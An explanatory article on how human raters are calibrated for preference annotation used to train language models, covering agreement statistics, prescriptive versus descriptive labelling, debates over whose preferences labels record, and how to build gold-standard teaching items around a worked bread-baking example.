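# Calibrating human raters for preference annotation with gold-standard examples, pilot rounds and assigned personas

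## How preference annotation works and how agreement is measured

In preference annotation, people called raters judge which of two or more responses to a prompt is better, following written instructions called guidelines. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pay raters and use their judgments to train and test the models.

Raters with the same guidelines in front of them often choose differently. Developers try to bring them closer together in several ways. They show raters gold items, which are examples whose answers people with authority over the standard have fixed in advance. They run a pilot round, a small trial before the main collection. Or they assign a rater persona, telling raters to judge as an expert, say, or as a casual user. All of this goes under the name of calibration, which here means bringing raters to apply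 the same standard. (In machine learning the word more often describes how well predicted probabilities match outcomes, which is a separate subject.)

Agreement scores measure whether raters agree with each other. Raters can agree on judgments that are wrong for the purpose, but a high score is easily mistaken for evidence that the judgments are right.

### From a prompt to a reward model

A preference label starts with a prompt, which developers write or take from logs of real conversations. One or two models produce a pair of responses. A rater reads the prompt, the responses and the guidelines, then records a choice, which may be a simple A or B or a point on a scale that also shows how much better the preferred response is. Some scales allow ties.

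In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA describe this routine at scale. They took prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations, generated responses with 17 models, and always paired responses from two different models. Three to five raters independently judged each pair on a six-point scale, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other. The scale had no midpoint, and raters had a separate option for pairs in which neither response was valid. They also justified each choice in a sentence or two. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions took part, and the dataset holds 40,476 pairs.

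Each label records only a comparison between responses. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on training from human feedback, Lambert points out that the "chosen" response is often incorrect. The rater only has to prefer it to the alternative, and both may be wrong.

Developers cannot ask a person about every response that a model produces during training, so they train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would choose. The reward model assigns each response a single number, its reward r. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

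P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The predicted odds depend only on the gap between the two rewards. A gap of zero means even odds, a gap of 1 means A wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Training adjusts the rewards so that the predicted odds best fit the recorded choices. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses with high rewards.

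The same formula also covers disagreement among raters. Suppose 70 of 100 raters pick A. Fitted to that pair alone, the formula gives a gap of about 0.85, whether the other 30 raters misread the prompt or wanted a different kind of answer. In *Lecture 8*, part of a course on the same material, Lambert says this one number combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste with the effects of the rater's culture and the interface the rater used.

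### The bread question

Suppose two responses answer the prompt "Why is my bread dense?" Response A is long, technical and accurate. It explains how gluten traps gas, how temperature affects yeast, and how to tell under-risen dough from over-risen dough. Response B gives three plain tips: knead for longer, let the dough double in size before baking, and mix the yeast with hot water. The last tip is slightly wrong, because warm water helps yeast but hot water can kill it.

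Two careful raters can disagree here without either making a mistake in any ordinary sense. One can choose A because everything in it is true and following B exactly may produce a worse loaf. The other can choose B because the question is short and casual, the person asking probably wants something to try this evening, and two of its three tips address the most common causes of the problem.

Other raters will arrive at the same two answers by other routes, and here it helps to separate three sources of disagreement.

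Carelessness is the simplest. A rater who skims both responses never notices the hot water and picks B because it is shorter.

Raters may also read the guidelines differently. If raters are told to choose the more helpful response and to take accuracy seriously, one will treat any factual error as disqualifying and another will weigh a small error against a large gain in clarity. Both are trying to apply the developer's standard, and the wording allows either reading.

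Raters can also disagree because their preferences really differ. Two raters can read with equal care and understand the guidelines the same way, but still disagree because one prefers explanations and the other prefers instructions.

There is little evidence on how disagreements divide among the three causes. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) gives a count from a related task, in which two raters judged whether a fact-checking note written for one social media post also applied to another. They differed on 48 of 186 cases. Thirteen of the 48 (27%) were caused by reading or attention errors, such as a missed keyword. Fourteen were about whether the post made a factual claim or only voiced an opinion, and the remaining 21 involved other matters of interpretation and background knowledge. Half of the 48 involved just two ambiguous notes. Preference annotation adds differences in taste,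 which hardly arise in a task like this one.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from five countries, who chose among four responses to everyday chatbot prompts. Three of the four responses were designed to express different values, and choices varied widely within every country. The paper gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people want a reply that affirms their faith and others want a secular one, and better guidelines would not show either group to be wrong. Researchers call annotation descriptive when raters report their own opinions, as they did in this survey, and prescriptive when raters set those opinions aside and apply one written standard.

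Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether certain pairs of responses are ambiguous no matter who judges them. They recruited 33 raters through a graduate computer science course to judge 720 pairs, with two raters per pair and deliberately generic instructions. The same raters judged the same material twice, once by choosing between the two responses and once by scoring each response separately from 1 to 5. The sets of items that provoked sharp disagreement in the two formats overlapped by only about a quarter. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the difficulty lies more in the design of the task than in the individual items. Random slips would scatter disagreement in much the same way, so the result does not show how much of it was due to carelessness. Separating the sources of disagreement takes deliberate work, usually during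 a pilot round.

### Four measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. With more than two raters, researchers average it over every pair.

Percent agreement is easy to understand but also easy to distort, and readers can't interpret it without knowing how ties were counted. Dsouza and Kovatchev's raters could answer A, B or no preference, and they gave identical answers on 59% of pairs. The figure rises to 81% if "no preference" counts as compatible with any answer. The gap is wider in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where human raters compared research ideas. They matched exactly on 44% of comparisons but picked opposite winners on only 10%.

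Chance is the other trap. Two raters who flip coins will agree on half of all pairs. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now known as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each chose the first response as often as they actually did, but without looking at the items.

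Suppose two raters judge the same 200 pairs, with these results:

| | Rater 2 picks the first response | Rater 2 picks the second response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 picks the first response | 87 | 33 | 120 |
| Rater 1 picks the second response | 23 | 57 | 80 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

The two raters both pick the first response on 87 of the 200 pairs and both pick the second on 57, so they agree on 144 pairs, or 72%. Rater 1 picks the first response 60% of the time and Rater 2 picks it 55% of the time. By chance they would both pick the first response on 0.60 × 0.55 = 33% of pairs, and both pick the second on 0.40 × 0.45 = 18%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.51, and kappa is (0.72 − 0.51) / 0.49, or about 0.43.

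If both raters instead pick the first response 80% of the time and still agree on 72% of pairs, chance agreement rises to 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and kappa falls to 0.04 / 0.32, or about 0.13. Most of the agreement now comes from both raters picking the first response, which they usually do anyway. Each rater picks the second response for 40 of the 200 pairs, but they both pick it for only 12, compared with the 8 expected by chance.

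In real data, raters can agree often and still have a low kappa when most labels are the same. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked raters to compare messages that AI agents had drafted on a user's behalf, and to mark whether each message leaked private information or left out something relevant. Raters agreed on leaks 78.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.558. They agreed on omissions almost as often, 75.8% of the time, but kappa was only 0.120. Raters had marked only 16.5% of messages as omitting anything, and two raters who each marked omissions at that rate would agree about 72% of the time by chance. One check in *PairPref* (2026) produced 97.75% agreement but a kappa of −0.010, because almost every label was the same.

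Whether preference data has this problem depends on how researchers code the choices. If they shuffle which response appears first and record choices by position, each rater will pick the first one about half the time, so chance agreement will be about 0.5 and kappa will be close to 2p − 1, where p is the proportion of choices on which the raters agree. If they record the same choices as "new model" or "old model", and raters favour the new model 80% of the time, kappa will be low, as in the second case above.

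Cohen's kappa works for exactly two raters. Fleiss' kappa extends it to larger groups in which every item receives the same number of labels. Each item's score is the share of rater pairs that agree. With three raters and two options, a unanimous item scores 1 and a two-to-one split scores 1/3, because only one of the three pairs agrees. The average score across items is the observed agreement. Chance agreement is calculated from how often the whole group uses each answer, and the two values are combined as in Cohen's kappa.

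Krippendorff's alpha approaches the matter from the side of disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing labels, which matters when thousands of raters each see a small slice of the data. It also lets researchers treat ratings that are close together on a scale as a smaller disagreement than ratings that are far apart. Weighted kappa also accounts for the size of disagreements, but between two raters. In its common quadratic form, a gap of two steps counts four times as much as a gap of one.

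Alpha and Cohen's kappa can differ even when two raters label everything, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these statistics, treats them as equivalent in that case. Alpha pools the raters' choices before calculating chance agreement, while Cohen's kappa keeps each rater's choices separate. If one rater picks the first response 70% of the time, the other picks it 40% of the time, and they agree on 60% of pairs, Cohen's kappa is 0.26 and alpha is about 0.20. Cohen's kappa is higher than alpha when raters lean in different directions, which is odd for a measure of whether people share a standard.

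Papers often label these numbers with words, such as "moderate" for a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60. The bands come from a 1977 article whose authors chose them by judgment, and James notes that the thresholds have never been generally accepted.

### Typical levels in recent datasets

Two people who compare model responses usually agree on about 70 to 80% of pairs, at least when the task has clear criteria. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured agreement in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. Sixteen experts, all with at least a master's degree, compared 5,651 pairs of long research reports, with three experts judging each pair. The researchers made the comparisons hard on purpose by discarding the weak reports and keeping the two best for each question.

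For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test set of legal questions, raters used a scoring rubric, and a double-blind check covered 5% of 1,331 pairs. In *TaP* (2025), three doctoral students judged 300 pairs and could call ties. In *AttuneBench* (2026), which concerns emotional intelligence, three raters chose between responses in personal conversations.

| Source | What raters compared | Percentage agreement | Kappa |
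|---|---|---|---|
| *AttuneBench* | Replies in emotional conversations | 57.6% | −0.02 to 0.23 |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | General chatbot responses, generic instructions | 59% (81% with ties as compatible) | 0.40 (weighted) |
| Lv and colleagues | Long research reports | 71.4% | 0.428 (Fleiss) |
| Tamber and colleagues | Agents' messages, with privacy at stake | 78.1% | 0.606 |
| *LegalRewardBench* | Legal answers, with a rubric | about 80% | – |
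| *TaP* | Chatbot responses, three doctoral students | near 80% | – |

The rows differ in too many ways to show what causes the spread in agreement, but subject matter clearly plays a part, since agreement also varies by subject within a single study. Among the experts Lv and colleagues recruited, kappa was 0.503 on law and regulation and 0.476 on science and technology, but only 0.371 on daily life, where the bread question would belong, and 0.348 on the arts.

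All three experts chose the same report on 57.8% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected if each had chosen at random. Lv and colleagues treat the 71.4% as a practical upper bound on how well any model could predict their labels. This bound seems too low, because they score their model against the majority of three votes, which is steadier than any single vote. James also warns against treating human agreement as a hard ceiling for machines.

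Some published figures are far higher, mostly because researchers removed conflicting labels after the raters had finished. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890, which they calculated after keeping only the three closest labels on each pair and dropping every pair on which those three still differed by more than two points. They also credit strict recruitment and quality control, but the effects of these cannot be separated from that of filtering using the final figure alone. An earlier dataset in the same series, *HelpSteer2* (2024), shows the size of the effect more clearly. Its raters scored single responses for helpfulness, and weighted kappa rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team kept the three closest labels and reviewed the work, then to 0.791 after further filtering. Dsouza and Kovatchev raised the weighted kappa for preferences in their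 own data from 0.40 to 0.64 by discarding the 13% of pairs with the sharpest disagreement, although the raters' judgments had not changed.

### Self-consistency, validity and calibration

Raters may also disagree with themselves. Self-consistency is how often one rater gives the same answer when shown the same item twice. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants came back after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 repeats. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better, which is not far above the 50% expected by chance. With so few people and pairs, the overall figure could easily be off by ten points. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one rater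 scored a set of AI-generated images twice, six months apart, and the two sets of scores had a weighted kappa of 0.54.

Raters' self-consistency limits how much they can agree with each other, even when they share the same standards. If all raters have the same underlying preference on every pair but each records it correctly only 80% of the time, with random errors on the rest, each will repeat an earlier choice on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. Any two raters will also agree on 68%. Low agreement is therefore weak evidence that raters hold different standards, unless someone has also measured each rater's self-consistency. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, the preferences that raters stated directly matched those implied by their own separate scores on 60% of pairs, about the same rate at which they matched another rater. The change of format may account for some of the mismatch between raters'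 stated preferences and their own scores.

Raters can agree perfectly and still produce judgments that lack validity, meaning that the judgments don't measure what they are meant to measure. If the guidelines told raters to choose the longer response, everyone would pick A on the bread question and kappa would approach 1 on a properly shuffled set, but the labels wouldn't show which responses help people bake. Ten professional bakers might also all choose A in good faith for a product whose users are mostly beginners, who would have been better served by B with its one error corrected. James points out that high agreement can come from oversimplified or biased guidelines, and that low agreement can reflect real ambiguity in the material.

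Calibration affects agreement directly, but it affects validity only through the standard the developer picks. It is a routine part of annotation work. In the typical six-week contract that Lambert describes, data arrive in weekly batches, the first weeks go largely to calibration, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early work than of the later work. Calibration works best when raters interpret the same sentence of the guidelines differently, because it can settle, for instance, whether one wrong tip about water temperature outweighs two good ones. It helps much less when a rater is tired. When raters want different things from an answer about bread, calibration can make their labels match only if the developer tells some of them to stop reporting what they want.

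## What raters are calibrated to: a written standard or their own opinions

The purpose of the labels determines whether raters should apply a written standard or report their own preferences. In prescriptive annotation, raters follow the standard even when they personally prefer the other response. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own opinions and the developer keeps the differences between them, as in a survey.

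In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) introduced the terms "prescriptive" and "descriptive" by analogy with linguistics, where prescriptive grammar sets out how people should speak and descriptive work records how they do. They treated neither approach as better in itself. A company that removes posts under its own content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher who wants to know how far people differ about hate speech needs descriptive ones. They complained that most datasets fell in between. Raters answered partly from loose instructions and partly from their own opinions, so the labels neither applied one standard nor measured the spread of opinion.

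The choice changes what a disagreement means. Under a prescriptive scheme, either a rater has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap, and the developer should fix whichever it is. Under a descriptive scheme, the disagreement may be a real difference of opinion, which the developer wanted to find, or a slip. Kappa can't separate the two, so for descriptive labels it measures at most how divided people are, though it is a rough measure of quality for prescriptive ones.

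Developers can ask raters for a descriptive judgment ("Which of these would you rather have received?") or a prescriptive one ("Which of these better meets the criteria in the guidelines?"). In the bread question, a rater who likes quick tips can answer B to the first version and A to the second, if the guidelines put accuracy first, without contradicting themselves. If the developer only asks which response is better, some raters will answer the first version and others the second, and they will disagree even if they have the same tastes and understand the guidelines equally well.

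### The hate speech experiment

Röttger and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter. They took 200 Twitter posts from an existing hate speech dataset, choosing only those on which the three original raters had split two to one. They recruited 60 raters in the UK through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and divided them into three groups of 20. All three groups labelled the same 200 posts, marking each as hateful or not hateful.

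| Question | Guidance | Percentage agreement | Kappa (Fleiss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Kappa was only 0.20 despite 73.9% agreement because the labels were lopsided. Together, the two figures imply that about 80% of all answers gave the same label.

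The raters in the short-definition group had a prescriptive question and a definition of hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group or its members. They agreed with each other no more than the raters who gave personal opinions did, and the posts that divided raters did not differ systematically between the two groups. Röttger and colleagues infer that raters with so little guidance fall back on their own views. If the same holds for preference annotation, an instruction such as "choose the more helpful response" mostly collects raters' own opinions, even though it is worded as a standard.

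The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the guidelines, because the group with detailed guidelines was also asked to disregard their feelings about the post, unlike the group with the short definition. Röttger and colleagues also measured only agreement. A kappa of 0.78 means that the raters read the guidelines in much the same way, but not necessarily as the guidelines' writers intended.

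Raters can probably also agree more easily on hate speech labels than on preference labels. For hate speech, the rater only has to decide whether one short post belongs in a category, and a policy can list much of what belongs there. A rater comparing two long responses may find one clearer and the other more accurate, so the guidelines would have to specify how to weigh clarity against accuracy for prompts that nobody has seen yet. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) makes this point about broad principles such as "avoid harm", which leave raters to work out the trade-offs in borderline cases.

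Raters can struggle to agree even on simple categories with detailed guidelines. In *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), pairs of raters used 12 guidelines to label 200 sentences as subjective or objective. They had difficulty reaching consensus even under a procedure that made their use of the guidelines visible. Raters who worked in the ordinary way reported relying less on the guidelines and more on their own criteria as the study went on.

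### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that when raters and designers disagree about a response, whose judgment should prevail depends on the raters' role. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model using raters' choices.) Raters may extend the designers' judgment, provide evidence, or exercise their own authority.

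When raters extend the designers' judgment because the designers can't read every pair themselves, the right answer to the bread question is whatever the designers would choose. If they would never reward a response with a false tip, the answer is A, and a rater who picks B has made a mistake even if most home bakers would pick B. To calibrate raters, the designers teach them using the bread pair, the answer and the reason, then check them on similar pairs. Agreement among raters is a useful check because they all have the same target, although they can also agree on a wrong guess about what the designers want. OpenAI worked this way on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences", as Coyne notes, and chose raters partly for agreeing with them.

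Raters who provide evidence tell the designers something new to them, which may be a fact. Whether hot water kills yeast, for example, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so the designers should look for raters who know about baking, and calibration should improve those raters' knowledge or habits of checking. A gold item about yeast needs support from outside the company, such as a test bake, and a rater who can show that the item is wrong should be able to overturn it.

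These raters also make their mistakes independently, so their majority vote can be more accurate than any one rater. Suppose three raters each have an independent 70% chance of judging the hot-water tip correctly. The majority will be right about 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). If a calibration session has taught all three that hot water is fine, they will all give the same wrong answer every time.

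Raters can also provide evidence about what people want. If they stand in for home bakers and split 60 to 40 in favour of B, that split is the finding, and a developer who pushes them to agree loses it. Calibration can still make sure that raters understand the question, read both responses to the end and use the scale correctly. Coyne advises against gold labels and agreement scores in this case. They would make sense, though, if the developer asked raters to predict which response most home bakers would prefer, then checked the predictions against a survey.

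Raters with authority have the right to decide what the model should do because of who they are, whether or not a correct answer exists. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. They would have to be a random or representative sample of the public, and the developer would probably have to consent to their decisions. Suppose a panel had to decide whether an assistant may give quick answers that contain small errors. The organisers could explain relevant facts, such as what hot water does to yeast, much as a court informs a jury. But if they showed the panel worked examples with approved verdicts, or dismissed members who disagreed with those verdicts, they would be taking back the decision they had given the panel. Coyne therefore regards any mixture of extension and authority as inconsistent.

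A single comparison can raise several kinds of questions, so Coyne recommends splitting them up. The designers' judgment suits questions of style, evidence suits factual accuracy and what a community finds offensive, and authority suits political controversy. For the bread question, bakers could check the advice while raters trained on the developer's style guide judged length and tone. Coyne acknowledges that the developer would still need a way to weigh accuracy against clarity, but replies that designers can apply the same three models to that question too.

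### Anthropic's 2022 data

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an influential early dataset whose raters mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with Anthropic's models. At each turn they saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one or, in separate sessions meant to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. The researchers hoped that diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd would make the dataset about as useful for the effort as a smaller one with stricter checks. They selected raters for the quality of their writing and conversation, and did not filter them by agreement.

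Afterwards the researchers labelled about 320 examples themselves and agreed with the raters about 63% of the time, which they called poor compared with similar projects. This figure doesn't measure how often the raters agreed with each other. If the researchers and the raters both chose each position about half the time, it corresponds to a kappa of about 0.26.

The largest reward model trained on the raters' choices agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did. Training on many labels averages out individual mistakes, so some of the disagreement was probably noise in single labels rather than a difference in standards. The 63% figure comes from an older project whose models and raters changed as it went along, and it is no guide to how companies collect preference data today.

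Bai and colleagues explain that the usual quality checks suited their project badly because raters wrote their own conversations and the researchers kept updating the models, which left no stable set of items to compare raters on. When raters reviewed each other's work, those who often raised difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores, because the choice between responses was harder. Dismissing raters for low agreement would therefore have removed some of those who asked the most demanding questions.

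The data were not purely descriptive either. Raters on the helpfulness task could open a page of worked examples, including a response faulted for quoting an exact air fare that the model had no access to. The researchers told raters that "lying isn't helpful", and they were in daily contact with a core group of about 30 raters to discuss hard cases as they came up. Coyne classes the project as a search for evidence and objects that these discussions diluted the raters' judgments with the researchers' own, though perhaps unavoidably.

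Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) say in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that mixtures of a developer's standard and raters' own opinions are common. They are concerned that developers often don't state which disagreements they will accept. Outsiders then can't easily tell the standard from the raters' opinions, which makes the standard hard to challenge.

### Whose preferences do the labels record?

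One argument against calibration is that it replaces the public's preferences with the developer's. It has three premises:

1. Without calibration, raters' choices express the public's preferences.
2. Calibration makes raters choose by a written standard instead.
3. The developer sets that standard.

If all three are true, calibrated labels record what the developer prefers where they would otherwise have recorded what the public prefers.

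The claim that uncalibrated choices express the public's preferences is the weakest of the three. Fleisig and colleagues point out that crowdworkers are unrepresentative. In the United States, for example, Mechanical Turk workers were disproportionately young and white. They also note that a few prolific raters can dominate a dataset. In the Anthropic project, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data when the researchers first reviewed their raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that many of the recorded answers are preferences at all.

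Uncalibrated choices can also look arbitrary. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o judge which response in each pair from Anthropic's harmlessness data better followed each of 21 principles. When at least one principle favoured one response and none favoured the other, human raters still chose the unfavoured response 28.9% of the time. However, the raters had never seen those principles, and some of the mismatches may be GPT-4o's errors.

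A defender of the argument can reply that projects with a bad sample of the public should recruit a better one, as Zhang and colleagues did for their survey in five countries, rather than overwrite the raters' opinions. That is fair, but it supports the argument only for projects that recruit such samples. When 20 crowdworkers supply most of the labels, calibration mostly replaces their preferences rather than the public's.

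The claim that calibration displaces raters' own views is better supported. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, raters with detailed guidelines agreed far more than raters who gave their opinions, so many of those with guidelines must have answered differently than they would have without them. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) draws on fieldwork at image-labeling companies and concludes that briefings, guidelines and quality control all serve to meet the demands of clients and the market.

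Calibration can bring labels closer to raters' own preferences by correcting mistakes. A rater who skimmed past the hot-water tip may learn in training to read more closely, and then choose A because that is the response the rater wanted all along. But the same training session may also teach that one false tip outweighs two good ones, which is a judgment about values. Agreement rises either way. Developers could separate the two effects by asking the same raters, after training, which response they would rather have received and which better meets the guidelines. If the answers often differ, the guidelines are changing labels in ways that go beyond correcting mistakes.

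The developer usually sets the standard. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023), a review of the field, notes that researchers influence the feedback they collect by writing the guidelines, even when they label nothing themselves. But the public can help write the standard too. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a process for gathering public input on the principles used to train a language model.

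OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the company's written standard with public opinion. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each prompt by their own preference. A model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches public opinion, because the ranking model had been trained on human preference data. OpenAI changed some passages in response and deferred or rejected other proposals.

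A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), used criteria that participants had rated and, in many cases, written themselves. The full collection holds about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, and many of them conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include relevant Islamic context. A condensed version keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt and includes neither of these. Hitzig and colleagues say this version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants.

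In a later test with new responses, individual participants preferred the response that scored higher on the criteria only a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking on about 75% of comparisons. So even a standard drawn from the public's own criteria can fit the average much better than it fits individuals. OpenAI also kept a good deal of control in these projects, since it chose the prompts, recruited the participants and decided which changes to adopt.

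Even if the argument is right that calibrated labels record the developer's preferences, calibration is objectionable only where the public's preferences should have decided the matter, and often they shouldn't. Whether hot water kills yeast, for example, doesn't depend on what most people prefer. On style, Coyne thinks the developer has a legitimate interest in how its product talks, and adds that leaving decisions with the developer makes it clear who is responsible for any harm. People can also criticize a written standard if the developer publishes it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as a public reference point that people can use to understand, critique and help improve the company's approach. Uncalibrated labels also impose a standard, the majority opinion of the raters, but nobody has written it down.

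These replies are much less convincing on subjects where reasonable people disagree and the answer affects them directly. People can criticise a published standard and still be unable to change it, which is why Coyne prefers authority to extension for political controversies. Bai and colleagues wrote that researchers alone should not decide how deployed models behave, and suggested that an independent organisation might create the preference data. The same difficulty arises when a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". If the guidelines rule out any mention of faith, raters who would have wanted a religious reply will mark such replies down, and their labels will agree with everyone else's.

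## Gold-standard examples: how they are chosen and what they teach

A developer who has settled on a written standard still has to show raters how it applies to real responses. Gold items do this by example, especially when each answer comes with the reason for it. (Developers also hide gold items in ordinary work to test raters, which is a separate use of the same material.)

### What makes an answer gold

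A gold answer rests on the authority of whoever owns the standard, so it stands even if most raters would have chosen the other response. A majority vote lacks that authority because it only records what the raters chose. If seven of ten raters pick B on the bread question and a developer therefore makes B the gold answer, the developer is only teaching the next group to copy the last one. *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) lists four possible causes of high agreement: a correct label, a cultural bias that the raters share, an ambiguity in the question, and cheating.

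An expert's opinion is better informed than a crowd's, but the developer may still decide against it, for instance when the expert is a professional baker and the product is for beginners.

Gold items also differ from the illustrations in many guidelines. An illustration explains a rule, but raters can read or skim it without committing to an answer. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance* describes an attempt to make handlers of specialist search dogs score searches more consistently by giving them a written list of benchmarks. The list was not enough for at least some handlers, and the researchers suggested that these handlers might benefit from discussing and seeing examples of the different levels. Setnik, Park and colleagues (2026) make the general point that "a rubric does not do the seeing for you" in *Teaching raters to see*, an account of rater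 training in medical education.

The "correct" answer to a preference question can rest on the designers' decision, a survey of users or partly on a checkable fact, and it helps to record the basis with each item. For example, a rater may object that most people would prefer response B. If the answer rests on the designers' decision, the objection doesn't affect it. If it rests on a guess about what home bakers prefer, the rater may be right and the item may need to change.

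Much of the research on training raters comes from employee appraisal, where researchers measure accuracy by comparing a rater's scores with "true scores". Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, note that experts generally provide these scores, and that some researchers prefer the more precise term "true score estimates". When a study reports that training made raters more accurate, it usually means the raters' scores moved closer to the experts' scores.

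### Building a teaching set

The best source of gold-standard examples is a sample of the pairs that raters will see, with real prompts and responses from current models. Pairs that a guideline writer makes up tend to have one glaring fault each, which real pairs seldom have. Le and colleagues took both their training and test items from a single set of search results that experts at an online retailer had already judged. Random sampling will miss rare but important cases, such as medical questions in a general dataset, so the developer has to add some by hand.

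Several people who know the standard well then label each pair independently and write down their reasons. Suppose three experts each apply the standard correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will all agree on 52% of pairs and be right on more than 98% of those. On the other 48% they will split two to one, and the majority will be right only 80% of the time, no more often than a single expert. If the experts confer before labelling, their mistakes are no longer independent, and unanimous agreement is much weaker evidence that a label is right.

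The split pairs therefore need adjudication. The experts compare reasons, and whoever owns the standard decides. Sometimes one expert has missed something, and pointing it out resolves the disagreement. Often the guidelines don't cover the case, and the decision becomes a new rule, which belongs in the guidelines as well as in the gold item. Some pairs remain a toss-up even after the experts understand each other's reasons. Setnik and colleagues expect training to make novice judgments more stable, while meaningful differences among experts may persist. The developer can drop a toss-up pair or keep it with a note that either answer is acceptable, which at least shows raters that they needn't agonise over similar cases.

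Raters need clear cases to learn what a rule means and borderline cases to learn where it stops applying. Unanimous pairs have the safest answers, but new raters would have agreed on most of them anyway, so a gold set should not consist only of these. Setnik and colleagues recommend starting with simple, isolated examples at different levels of quality, contrasting adjacent levels, and moving gradually to realistic material in which several features vary at once. They warn that raters who reach the realistic material without the basics face too much mental load and rate less consistently.

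The written reason in a gold item should point to something in the responses. Setnik and colleagues treat separating what raters observe from what they infer as a core skill, and it is also useful for people who write gold items. For example, any rater can check the observation "B tells the reader to mix the yeast with hot water", but a rater who reads the inference "B is careless" learns little about how to judge the next pair.

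The number of items depends on how long each takes to study. In *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) tried giving crowdworkers one, two or three long worked examples and settled on two after some workers found three unreasonable. Le and colleagues, whose items took seconds, required 20 before the main task began and then mixed in five more for every 20 ordinary items.

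### A gold item for the bread question

Suppose the designers want accuracy to come first when an error matters to the user, and want responses to suit the question in other respects. Their gold item might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | "Why is my bread dense?" |
| Response A | A long, accurate explanation of gluten, yeast temperature, and under- and over-risen dough |
| Response B | Three short tips, the last of which is to mix the yeast with hot water |
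| Gold answer | A is better, but not much better |
| Rule | An error that could spoil the user's result outweighs a gain in clarity |
| Reason | Hot water can kill yeast, so a reader who follows B may bake an even denser loaf. B is easier to use and its other two tips are sound, which keeps the gap from being large. |
| What would change the answer | If B said "warm water", B would be better, because the question is short and casual and A is longer than it needs to be. |
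| Basis | The designers' decision for the rule, and a test bake for the claim about yeast |

The entry on what would change the answer matters most for teaching. From the bread item alone, a rater could just as well learn to prefer the longer response, or the more technical one. A companion item in which B reads "warm water" and wins would correct both mistakes, because the two items differ by only one word. In another companion, B could give correct advice but the wrong century for the invention of commercial yeast. That error doesn't affect the loaf, so B would win again under the designers' rule. Together, the three items show where the rule stops applying, which is hard to do in one sentence of the guidelines.

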